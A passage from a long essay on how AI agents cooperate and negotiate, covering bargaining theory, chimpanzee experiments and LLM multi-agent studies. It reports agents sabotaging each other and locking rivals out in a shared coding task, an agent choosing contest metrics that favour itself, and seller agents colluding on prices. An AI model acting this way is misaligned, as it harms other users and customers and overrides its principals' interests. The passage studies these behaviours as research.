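| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest and generally the weakest model, cooperated in about half its decisions, but in only about a fifth in the public goods game. Earlier studies by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. But reasoning made little difference in CoopEval, since the newer models without it defected too.

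The results with mechanisms suggest that capable models follow incentives, whether these favour cooperation or defection. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode always donated with gossip and never without it. Selection had a similar effect in CoopEval. It removed GPT-4o's unrewarded cooperation when there was no mechanism and favoured cooperative play when there was one.

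Cooperation fell steeply when partners changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the score was 0.77 with a fixed partner but 0.41 and 0.36 under the two reputation systems. In the traveller's dilemma, it fell from 0.36 to almost zero. The models were less cooperative towards a partner that had cooperated in its last round than towards one with no history, which is the opposite of what makes a reputation system work. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler system's score also fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of future rounds rose from 70% to 90%, although a higher chance should have made a good reputation more valuable.

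Emanuel Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts state the new incentives explicitly, while a reputation system leaves each agent to interpret a history. The agents also had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another. This may explain why Zhu and colleagues' agents, whose gossip included judgments as well as records of behaviour, did better. Reputation worked almost perfectly in the stag hunt, a game like the crate example in which an agent gains by joining a willing partner. Agents using the simpler reputation system averaged 4.96 points out of 5, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism. An agent can use a history to judge whether a partner will turn up, even if it can't work out whom to punish.

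Contracts had the highest average, but an agent can still lose by signing a contract that makes the group richer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts in the public goods game, less than the 1 point each player gets when everybody defects. Its results varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute the low average to Claude sometimes being too generous.

### Do simple games predict anything?

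The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more tests using games like the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to reveal how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The games are too simple, and small changes of wording can alter a model's choices. The games also appear in training data, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A model that pursues its goals poorly may also cooperate by mistake, which would give false reassurance.

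Some of GPT-4o's apparent cooperation may have been poor play. In some cases it identified one action as best whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde also reports a follow-up experiment in which models cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them. It made little difference whether the similarity score was based on a meaningful comparison or was arbitrary.

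CoopEval partly answers the objection by hiding the names of the games and actions, though the models still did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because they had seen so much of it. The comparison between mechanisms is also more reliable than the scores. A model that is unusually friendly in all simple games will score higher both with and without contracts, so the difference between the two scores may still hold. But that difference won't carry over to a real market if the models handle contracts well only because the contracts in the study were short and the software enforced them perfectly. Tewolde and colleagues accept that their ranking applies to particular versions of each mechanism and could change with others.

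The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying one property of an agent at a time, such as whether it keeps a promise at a cost to itself, across many different tasks. Researchers could then use simulated games to check whether agents with that property behave as predicted. This seems a better use of simple games than treating a high score as evidence that an agent is safe. A high score may also be undesirable. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two sellers who cooperate fully keep their prices high, so their customers pay more.

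### The agent or its surroundings

Removing an institution is one way to find out where cooperation comes from. The models that averaged 0.801 with contracts averaged 0.072 without them, so their motive to cooperate came mostly from their surroundings. An agent with an other-regarding preference might keep cooperating without contracts. Tewolde intends cooperation to depend on the surroundings, because the designer of a marketplace can't choose the goals of the agents that visit it but can change the rules under which they meet.

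Under a strict reading of the definition used here, an agent bound by a fine of 2.5 isn't cooperating, because cooperation involves giving something up or taking a risk, and once the contract is in force the agent would lose by doing anything else. An agent playing tit for tat still gives up 2 points now for a return that may never come. It does so by its own rule, not because a contract binds it, although the rule benefits the agent only where partners are likely to meet again.

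Agents also differ in how well they use the same institution. With mediation available, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86, while GPT-4o scored 0.24 because it often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly best. The models partly designed the institutions in CoopEval, including the fines that gave them a motive to cooperate. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. One well-designed proposal was often enough, since the other models usually voted for it and then accepted it.

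## Negotiation without understanding the other side

In CoopEval, the models settled the terms of their contracts by voting. Two agents beside a crate can't do that, because neither can outvote the other. They have to exchange proposals until they find one that suits both, or give up. Each agent needs an outside option to compare deals with, a way to make proposals, and rules for accepting or refusing them and for conceding. The pair also needs something to hold both sides to the deal, such as a contract or a deposit. None of this requires an agent to have any view of what its partner thinks, but the rules it follows affect how much it gets and how often the talks fail.

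### Dividing the crate

Suppose the two agents, A and B, have different outside options. A gets 3 by foraging, while B knows a better patch and gets 4. The crate is still worth 10 and lifting it still takes 1 off each agent's payoff, so together they net 8. That is 1 more than the 7 they would get by foraging separately, and they have to agree on how to divide this surplus.

The formal theory of such problems began with the mathematician John Nash in the early 1950s, as Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, note. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should waste nothing, and it should treat the two sides alike if their positions are alike. It should also stay the same if one side measures its payoffs in different units, or if somebody rules out deals that the two wouldn't have chosen anyway. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which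 is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If A nets *x*, B nets 8 − *x*, and the product is

(*x* − 3)(8 − *x* − 4) = (*x* − 3)(4 − *x*).

This is largest when *x* is 3.5, so A nets 3.5 and B nets 4.5. A therefore takes 4.5 of the crate's 10 and B takes 5.5. Each gains 0.5 over foraging. B gets more in total only because it would have more if the talks failed.

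A rival theory, the outside option principle, gives a different answer. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* analyses a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. The principle predicts that patient players will settle on half of what the keener buyer would pay, unless the other buyer would pay more than that. If the keener buyer values the goods at 10, a second buyer who would pay 4 has no effect on the price of 5, but one who would pay 6 raises it to 6. The reasoning is that a threat to leave for a worse deal is not credible. In the crate example, half of 8 is 4, and neither agent can get more than that elsewhere, so each would net 4, which is no better for B than foraging.

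Which answer fits depends on the outside options. If another pair might take the crate while A and B are haggling, every refusal risks sending both back to foraging, and Nash's split is the better prediction. If the crate is safe and talks can break down only when one of them leaves, the outside option principle fits better. Even then, the theory doesn't give a single answer, because the same analysis of the two buyers also allows a wide range of other prices.

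### Taking turns

Nash's solution identifies a deal but doesn't explain how two selfish agents would reach it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes a procedure. One player proposes a division of a pie, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they swap roles and play another round, with no limit on the number of rounds. Later payoffs count for less, as in repeated games, so a share of the pie is worth less the longer the players take to agree.

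Suppose the discount factor (the weight δ in those games) is 0.9 for both players, and let *x* be the share that a proposer can get. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and get *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9*x*, and keeps the rest:

*x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, so *x* = 1/1.9, or about 0.526.

The responder gets the other 0.474 and accepts at once. With discount factors *d*₁ for the first proposer and *d*₂ for the responder, the first proposer's share is (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 71% of the pie against a less patient responder with 0.8, and 36% if the two factors are swapped.

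The same arithmetic works for the crate if the drawback of delay is the risk of losing it. Suppose there is a 10% chance after each refusal that another pair takes the crate. If A proposes first, it gets 0.526 of the surplus and nets 3.526. If B proposes first, A nets 3.474. As the risk shrinks, both figures approach Nash's 3.5.

Small changes to the procedure can greatly change the outcome. Rubinstein also considered players who each pay a fixed cost for every round of delay. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the responder's, the proposer gets the whole pie. In Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. The responder then gets the 0.526 share instead of the proposer. An agent that had learned to propose first whenever possible would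 do slightly worse under these rules.

To work out the right offer, a player has to know the other's discount factor and rely on the other to reason in the same way, which is difficult with a stranger. An agent could instead learn from experience which offers succeed, as Bachrach and colleagues' agents did when they recruited teammates for a prize.

### Conceding in steps

Programmers often want agents to negotiate by simpler rules. In the monotonic concession protocol, which the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described, both agents propose a deal in every round. They reach agreement as soon as one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. Otherwise, each must either repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other side. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end without a deal.

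The protocol doesn't determine who should concede, so Rosenschein and Zlotkin added a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which compares how much risk of a breakdown each side could bear. Suppose A starts by asking for 0.9 of the surplus and B for 0.8. A would get 0.2 by accepting B's proposal, losing 0.7 of the 0.9 it asked for, so it should hold out as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 0.7/0.9, or 78%. For B, the figure is 0.7/0.8, or 88%. A can bear less risk, so it concedes just enough that B will have to concede next.

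Both fractions have the same top line, the amount by which the two demands overlap. The rule therefore comes down to something very simple here: whoever is asking for more of the surplus gives way. In steps of 0.1, the talks go like this:

| Round | A asks for | B asks for | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| **2** | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| **3** | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |
| **4** | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
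| **5** | 0.5 | 0.5 | Agreement |

They end up at Nash's split of 3.5 and 4.5, as agents that follow Zeuthen's rule generally do if the steps are small. But each has to know the other's outside option to measure the surplus, and B can gain by lying about its own. If A believes that B gets 4.6 from foraging, the surplus appears to be only 0.4, and they divide that evenly, so A gets 3.2 and B gets 4.8. If A also lies and claims that it gets 3.6, the two outside options appear to add up to 8.2, and they find no deal although both would have gained from one.

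An agent can avoid relying on its partner's claims by conceding on a fixed schedule. Suppose A starts at 0.9 again and drops by 0.1 each round, while B starts at 0.8 and drops by 0.05. After five steps A is asking for 0.4 and B for 0.55, so they can agree. Neither needs to know anything about the other, and they will always reach a deal if one is possible and both keep conceding. But the agent that concedes more slowly gets more, so each has a reason to slow down.

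### Random traders

An agent can trade without even a schedule. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random. Ladley (2012) describes the experiment in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Twelve traders took part in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer knew only what the goods were worth to it, and each seller knew only its own costs. The programs picked whole-number prices between 1 and 200. One kind could name any price in that range, while the other could not name a price at which it would lose money.

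Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' combined profit as a share of the maximum possible. Programs that couldn't trade at a loss reached about 99%, close to the result for business students in the same market. Programs without this restriction reached about 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency came mostly from its rules, and that the traders' motives, intelligence and learning mattered little.

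*Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, argues that the restriction is a fact about the traders, who refuse any deal that leaves them worse off. Gode and Sunder had described it as a budget constraint that the market imposes, but whoever runs a market cannot know what the goods are worth to a buyer and has no reason to stop one from overpaying. Gjerstad and Shachat's reading seems right, and it makes the experiment more useful for working out what a negotiator needs. The programs had an outside option of zero and a rule for refusing anything worse. Removing that rule lowered the market's efficiency by about nine points.

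Random traders are also poor at finding a stable price. In Gjerstad and Shachat's simulations, the typical spread of prices within a trading period (the standard deviation) was 8.53, compared with 1.70 among people. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, had already found that the average price could be far from the theoretical one when supply and demand weren't symmetrical. A little learning fixed the problem in both cases. Cliff and Bruten's improved traders used an elementary form of machine learning and came much closer to human results. Gjerstad and Shachat point to a model whose traders use the public record of past bids to estimate how likely others are to accept a price, without attributing any thoughts to the bidders. Its spread was 1.74.

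Random proposals would also work for the crate, but slowly. A and B could take turns proposing a random division of the 10, with A refusing any share of 4 or less and B refusing any share of 5 or less. One proposal in ten would satisfy both, so they would need ten on average. The accepted deals would be spread evenly over the range acceptable to both, and A's average net payoff would be 3.5, the same as in Nash's solution. But if each refusal carried a 10% risk of losing the crate, they would lose it almost half the time.

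Two parties bargaining alone also lack the protection of a market, where a buyer who fails to agree with one seller can soon meet another's price. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, studied auctions with one buyer and one seller, each of whom knew only their own value for the goods. In their setting, strategic players can reach an equilibrium in which every worthwhile trade happens, but no such equilibrium exists if some players naively bid exactly what the goods are worth to them. A machine built to bid honestly can therefore make bargaining between two parties less efficient, even though honesty seems like the safest rule to give it.

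### Chimpanzees at two trays

Animals can negotiate without making explicit proposals. In 2009 Alicia Melis, who had run the experiment on recruiting partners to pull a rope, published a negotiation experiment with Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello. According to their summary, quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Simian Oeconomicus II*, pairs of chimpanzees had to choose between two trays of food, and pulling in either tray took both animals. One tray held equal rewards, such as 5 each, and the other held unequal ones, such as 10 for the dominant animal and 1 for the subordinate. If they didn't pull the same tray, neither got anything.

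The pairs succeeded in 78–94% of trials, depending on the experiment. Dominant animals preferred the unequal tray, but subordinates got their way in 22–56% of trials. The animals gave each other no clear signals, even when they stood waiting at different trays for up to three minutes. Going to a tray served as a proposal, staying there as a refusal, and walking to the partner's tray as a concession.

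Zeuthen's rule implies that the dominant animal should have given way, because it would lose half of its 10 by accepting the equal tray, while the subordinate would lose four fifths of its 5 by accepting the unequal one. Nash's product also favours the equal tray, by 25 to 10. The subordinates' limited success suggests that rank, which appears in neither formula, also affected the result. Melis and her colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees were aware of their partners' strategies, so the experiment doesn't show that they understood nothing about each other. It shows that two animals can settle a conflict over food without language or, as far as anyone could tell, a shared norm of fairness.

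Neither chimpanzee in that experiment had an outside option. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) added one in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*. One ape, the proposer, chose between two divisions of food, for example 5 pieces for itself and 1 for its partner, or 3 each. The partner could accept or, in some sessions, take 2 pieces from a separate compartment instead, which left the proposer with nothing. Proposers chose the selfish division less often when the partner had this alternative, and partners used it more often after a selfish offer.

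A proposer might have foreseen that its partner would refuse, or it might have learned from earlier refusals that selfish offers fail. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano favour learning because it requires less of the ape. But they found that the apes' strategies didn't change with experience over the test sessions, which is some evidence against learning unless a few early refusals were enough. Only nine apes took part, so a gradual change would have been hard to detect.

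An earlier experiment with six chimpanzees, reported in *Chimpanzees' understanding of social leverage* (Sánchez-Amaro, Duguid and colleagues, 2018), found less skill. If one chimpanzee pulled a rope, it got 1 piece of banana and its waiting partner got 3, so each did best by waiting for the other to pull. A chimpanzee with 2 pieces in reserve had less to lose by holding out for the 3, but the animals didn't use their reserve this way. Holding out meant doing nothing and risking a loss as time ran out, whereas in the later experiment an ape could refuse by opening a different door. An outside option may be much easier to use when refusing is a definite act, and a designer can easily give artificial agents a definite way to refuse.

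### Why talks still fail

Two agents may understand their own interests perfectly and still fail to reach a deal that would benefit them both. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines why this would happen to rational AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. The main causes are private information, an inability to make binding promises, and conflicting commitments.

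Private information can make a risky offer worthwhile. Suppose A can make only one offer and doesn't know whether B would get 4 or 2 from foraging. If A offers a little over 4, B will accept in either case, and A nets about 4. If A offers a little over 2, A nets about 6 if B accepts and gets 3 if B refuses. With even odds, the low offer brings A about 4.5 on average, so A makes it. But half the time B would get 4 from foraging and refuses, and both miss a deal that would have made them better off.

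B could tell A that it gets 4, but it would say the same if it got 2, so it needs to offer evidence that A can check, such as a look at the patch where B forages. A is missing a fact about B's payoffs, and even an excellent understanding of B's thoughts would help only to the extent that it revealed that fact. Clifton suggests that AI systems might solve the problem by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the deal requires. This would let an agent prove one fact without exposing a weakness. But a complex system may be too hard to inspect, and early systems may be able to start a conflict well before they can make and use such copies.

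An agent that hears from several sources can also compare their reports. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model that any of them might lie. Ignoring any scout that two others have contradicted works well in this test. As the rate of lying increased, Claude Mythos 5 still picked the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In a negotiation between two agents, there may be no other source to compare.

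Clashing commitments are harder to deal with, because they can arise even when both sides know all the payoffs. Dutta (2023) discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle between rival attempts at commitment. If A can bind itself to accept no less than 0.8 of the surplus, and B learns this before making its own commitment, B's best reply is to take the remaining 0.2. But B may already have bound itself to the same demand. Suppose each agent can either bind itself to 0.8 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the surplus evenly, and two bound agents get no deal. If B binds itself with probability *p*, A can expect 0.8(1 − *p*) from binding itself and 0.2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) from staying flexible, so binding is better whenever *p* is below 0.6. If each agent thinks the other's probability of binding is below 0.6, both will bind themselves and get nothing.

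*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes a gentler version in which each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, because both sides stop when a bit more toughness isn't worth the risk. A binding commitment removes the option of being slightly less tough.

Clifton points out that better technology for making promises could make things worse. The same device that stops B from taking its share and leaving also lets B bind itself to an extreme demand. One partial remedy is a conditional commitment, such as "I insist on 0.8, but if you have bound yourself too, we split evenly." This prevents a breakdown only if the two agents' fallback rules are compatible, so agents would benefit from agreeing on a fallback before a dispute arises.

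### Three agents and one program

Some of these failures also appear in experiments with language models. *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Jiang and Akçakır, 2025) tested models in role-played negotiations where each side had an outside option. Without an explicit instruction to cooperate, the models' success rate was 50–80% lower than with one, and 50–60% lower than people's in earlier studies. Giving the models an agreeable personality made little difference. An instruction to cooperate changes what a model is trying to do without giving it any information about its partner, so a lack of insight into the other side probably wasn't the main problem.

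Anthropic gave its agents incompatible instructions. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to convert one shared Python program, each into a different target language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, and in other runs all but one gave up. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way.

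That figure describes how the runs ended, and many were far from peaceful before then. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then undid its actions. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

The agents that reached a truce typically explained what they had been told to do, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide. Much of the conflict was therefore due to private information, which was unusually easy to share because an agent lost nothing by revealing its instructions. Anthropic suspects that the successful models were better at considering what others were thinking and at recognising when to stop, but the comparison can't separate these explanations from other differences between the models. One test would be to give the older models a fixed rule that if somebody keeps undoing their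 work, they should leave a note with their instructions and ask for the other side's. If they then reached truces as often as Mythos 5, that would suggest they had mainly lacked the habit of exchanging instructions, rather than insight into the other side.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents proposed a contest in which they would measure how well the program performed in each programming language, and the winner would keep the program. A contest suited this dispute because the three agents couldn't divide the program. Clifton discusses a similar case, in which two countries could draw lots for a holy site that they cannot divide, but the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it. Nothing bound the losing agents either, yet they conceded to the agent working in Rust and gave up on their own users' instructions.

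The contest wasn't entirely neutral, because the Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem fair to the others but would probably favour Rust. It also reminded itself to avoid being seen as "metric shopping", so it was plainly considering how its proposal would look and had some model of the other side. This may or may not amount to human-like social cognition. An agent could make such a proposal with less social reasoning, by keeping a list of standard ways to settle disputes (a contest, a coin toss, a human referee) and offering the one that gives it the best chance among those the others accept.

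### Bargaining over a shared computer

The agents in that experiment met once, but agents that deal with each other repeatedly have more to bargain with, because they can offer a later favour for a concession now. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied five coding agents that had separate tasks but shared one computer for running programs. Each agent had a private deadline and 1,000 credits. In each round of negotiation, the agents stated what place in the queue they wanted, how long they wanted it for, and how much they would bid. They could then exchange private messages before voting on the order. The researchers told them to treat the bids as the main criterion.

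Some form of negotiation was better than none. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

The agents in SCARCE went beyond the auction they were given. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, traded favours, formed standing agreements to take turns, and expressed concern about their reputations. One kept an earlier deal to its own disadvantage, reasoning that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." They also invented rules. One agent suggested breaking ties by task number, because every agent could apply that rule without discussion, and another later cited it as established practice. Older and cheaper models mostly used ordinary queueing rules, such as letting the shortest job go first.

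Kumar and colleagues then removed the agents' memory of earlier rounds. This table gives the share of negotiation rounds in which GLM-5.3 agents showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Trading favours** | 18% | 0% |
| **Forming coalitions** | 27% | 0% |
| **Staying loyal to a coalition** | 6% | 0% |
| **Protecting a reputation** | 6% | 0% |

The zeros are not surprising, since an agent can't return a favour it doesn't remember, but they do suggest that the agents weren't just repeating phrases about goodwill from their training. Memory alone wasn't enough, since the cheaper models showed almost none of this behaviour, and making them reason for longer didn't produce it. Language models classified the behaviour from what the agents wrote, which may exaggerate how much a promise affected the queue. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether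 the arrangements helped the group get more work done. Some arrangements broke down late in a run, when former allies started bidding against each other.

Extra wealth gave an agent only a temporary advantage. When one GLM-5.3 agent started with 500 extra credits, it won first place in 45% of rounds while it had more than two thirds of its budget. It spent heavily, and once it had less than a third left, it won only 11%, below the 20% that five equal agents would average. Agents with too little time left to finish a task sometimes bid nothing, though their users might have wanted them to keep trying. These agents were comparing the value of a slot with the value of doing without it, the same rule that stops a carrier from accepting less than it could get by foraging.

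### Deals at other people's expense

A successful negotiation benefits its participants, but not necessarily anyone else. A few of the coalitions in SCARCE gave slots to a favoured partner over another agent with an equally good claim. This happened in 2% of rounds with Opus 5 and 6% with GLM-5.2. Kumar and colleagues compare the standing agreements to take turns with bid rotation, a form of collusion in which companies agree in advance who will win each contract. If cheaper models can't join such coalitions, the people who use them could wait longer.

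The conflict with outsiders was sharper in Anthropic's pricing experiment, where three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximise its own profit. The product cost each agent 10 wholesale, and in the standard theory of this game, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still used the public board listing their prices to match each other to the penny.

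It doesn't take much to sustain such an arrangement. Suppose three sellers charge 20 and share 30 customers, so each makes a profit of 100. If one cuts its price to 19 and keeps the others' customers, it makes 270. But if the others see the new price on the board and match it before anyone buys, all three make 90, and the one that cut its price has gained nothing. A program that always matches the lowest listed price and never cuts first would keep the price at 20 without a word to its rivals. (Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because sellers who had competed all the way down to 10 would match too. The sign to look for is a shared price that stays well above cost.)

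Anthropic also found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, which makes an unspoken agreement easier to reach. This tendency hurt the agents themselves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, because they all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. In the pricing game it hurt the customers, and banning private messages didn't protect them because the sellers could get all the information they needed from the public board.

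## What human-like social cognition adds

A seller can match the lowest price on a public board without any insight into its rivals, because the board shows all the information it needs. Most simple mechanisms also depend on information that somebody has supplied. Tit for tat works once somebody has labelled one move as cooperating and the other as defecting, and a contract works once somebody has listed the acts that bring a fine. The strongest case against these mechanisms is that they fail when nobody has done this. People cooperate on tasks that nobody has prepared for them, with partners they have never met, and they seem to do this by working out what the others want, believe and intend.

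### Intending to act together

People on a crowded pavement adjust to each other's movements, but they aren't walking together. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) proposes five conditions that distinguish acting together from this kind of adjustment. Its example is two people travelling to Boston, but the conditions apply equally well to two agents moving a crate.

1. Each intends that the two of them carry the crate, not just that it lifts its own end.
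2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. In the Boston case, this rules out throwing one's companion into the boot of the car.
3. Each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and intends each to respond to what the other does. If one plans to use the ramp and the other the stairs, they have to settle it.
4. Each will keep its intention only as long as the other does.
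5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

An agent that only wants the crate moved has reason to help a struggling partner when that is the easiest way to move it. If the agent meets Bratman's conditions, its goal also includes the partner's participation, so it has reason to help whenever the partner needs it. It doesn't have to care about the partner for the partner's own sake, and the two can have different reasons for taking part. Bratman also argues that they don't have to owe each other anything.

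He claims only that the conditions are enough for shared intention, and allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. His account therefore can't show that simple mechanisms will fail.

### A partner who stops

The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes the stronger claim that shared goals separate human cooperation from that of other animals. *Shared Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) describes joint activities in which each partner has the goal that they act together, and both know together that they share this goal. They attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal, each from their own perspective. They may also make a commitment ("Want to?" "Sure"), which entitles each to rebuke the other for shirking or taking too much of the proceeds. Members of larger groups follow norms and enforce them on others.

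The difference seems to lie in social skills rather than general intelligence. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, report a large set of tests given to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. All three did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social problems, such as learning by imitation and reading intentions. Tomasello and Moll argue that the children's advantage didn't come from dealing with their own species, because earlier research had found that this made no difference on many of the tasks, and the children were, if anything, the shyest.

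Warneken, Chen and Tomasello ran a more direct test in *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* (2006), in which an adult stopped in the middle of a joint activity. Every child, aged 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to get the adult to resume. None of the three young chimpanzees did, even when the activity could get them food. Tomasello and Moll conclude that the chimpanzees had worked alongside the adult without forming a joint goal.

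Three chimpanzees raised by humans and tested with a human partner provide limited evidence for a claim about the species. Melis's chimpanzees unlocked a door to fetch a partner, so chimpanzees can recruit. Horner, Bonnie and de Waal (2005) dispute that only humans share intentions, citing coordination and collaboration among chimpanzees. Tomasello acknowledges that the dispute continues, but asks why apes haven't created human-like culture if they have these abilities.

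The children may instead have wanted the game to continue and treated the adult as a social tool, as Beki treated her companions. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) tested this in *Collaborative partner or social tool?* with 24 children aged 27 months. Two of the games needed both players, and the child could continue the other two alone. The adult stopped playing either by accident (she dropped her toy and said "whoops") or on purpose.

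The children encouraged their partner with gestures in 33% of trials when she was unable to continue, and in 19% when she was unwilling. They did so about equally often whether they needed her (25%) or not (27%). A simple mechanism could produce the first difference, since a toddler may have learned that handing back a toy works after an accident and fails after a refusal. The second result is harder to reconcile with the view that children treat a partner as a social tool. But it may show that children enjoy playing with someone, which concerns their goals more than their understanding. A designer could give a machine a similar goal by rewarding it for joint play.

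### Do these accounts ask too much of children?

Minimalists, who look for the least that joint action requires, think Bratman's conditions can't describe how joint action begins. Several psychologists believe that acting jointly from around the first birthday helps children come to understand minds. Butterfill points out that this can't be right if joint action always involves intentions about other people's intentions, because children would already need much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to give them. His argument doesn't depend on the exact age at which children understand intentions.

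Adults don't always need such intentions either. Colleagues who regularly meet for lunch at the same place and time can coordinate by habit. But Butterfill accepts that habit fails when the aim is new, the circumstances are unusual or the partner is unfamiliar. People then have to track each other's intentions, or some substitute for those intentions.

Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, replies that one-year-olds already meet most of Bratman's requirements. Twelve-month-olds point out a fallen object more often to an adult who didn't see it fall. In another experiment, 14-month-olds tidied toys into a basket with an adult, who then pointed at one more toy. The infants put it in the basket, but rarely did so when a different adult pointed, which suggests that they kept track of what they were doing with whom. Carpenter found little evidence either way on whether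 children this young understand commitments, but three-year-olds behave as if they do. Warneken and colleagues cite a finding that three-year-olds who already had their own reward kept working until their partner had one too, while chimpanzees in a similar situation did not.

Bratman answers that the complicated parts of a shared intention can be implicit. They may consist of dispositions to respond to a partner's role and to react with an "oh darn it!" after letting the partner down. This brings him close to the minimalists, because a designer could build many such dispositions into an agent without giving it thoughts about thoughts. They then disagree mostly about how many situations the dispositions can cover, a question that computer models can help to answer.

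### An agent that looks for its own kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which maximises

own payoff + Σ (belief that *j* is a Reciprocator × *j*'s payoff),

where the sum covers every other player *j*. The belief does the job of the weight *w* in an other-regarding preference, but it changes as the agent learns about its partner.

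Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. A Reciprocator gives if its belief exceeds 1/3. It starts with a 50% probability that its partner is a Reciprocator, 25% that its partner is selfish and 25% that its partner is an unconditional altruist. Each player does the opposite of what it intends 1% of the time.

If Alice moves first and keeps her money, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to 2%, because a Reciprocator would have given. If Bob had kept his money first, Alice's refusal would raise his belief to 66%, because a Reciprocator would by then think Bob selfish and refuse him. Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him to make this inference. The model avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by having each player work out what an outsider who had seen the same events would conclude.

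Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agents in games with two or three players, in which the number of options, their costs and their benefits kept changing. The researchers simulated populations of ten, in which agents tended to copy the types that earned more. Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish agents until the error rate reached about 30%. They also did well when partners never met twice but everyone saw every act, although selfish agents won if players misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw.

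In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed against tit for tat, more forgiving versions of it, and extortion strategies. The older cooperative rules broke down once the error rate passed 10%, while the Reciprocator still won at two or three times that rate.

This is good evidence that the Reciprocator is a strong design, but weaker evidence that its strength comes from understanding minds. Its rivals in the prisoner's dilemma used at most one past round, while the Reciprocator used the whole history. It also started with a list of the types it might meet. Much of its advantage when errors occur could therefore come from memory and statistics. A fairer comparison would be with a rule that tolerates two defections in the last ten rounds.

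Tit for tat couldn't play the varied games because no option was labelled as cooperative. The agent closest to a simple reciprocator in those games tried to keep its total payoff level with its partner's, and it lost. But another simple rule could have played. It would record how much each partner gave compared with what the partner could have given, and help those with good records. This rule needs only the payoffs, which every player could see. The Reciprocator is good at telling a justified refusal from a selfish one, but the simple rule would struggle to do this unless it also recorded whom each partner had refused.

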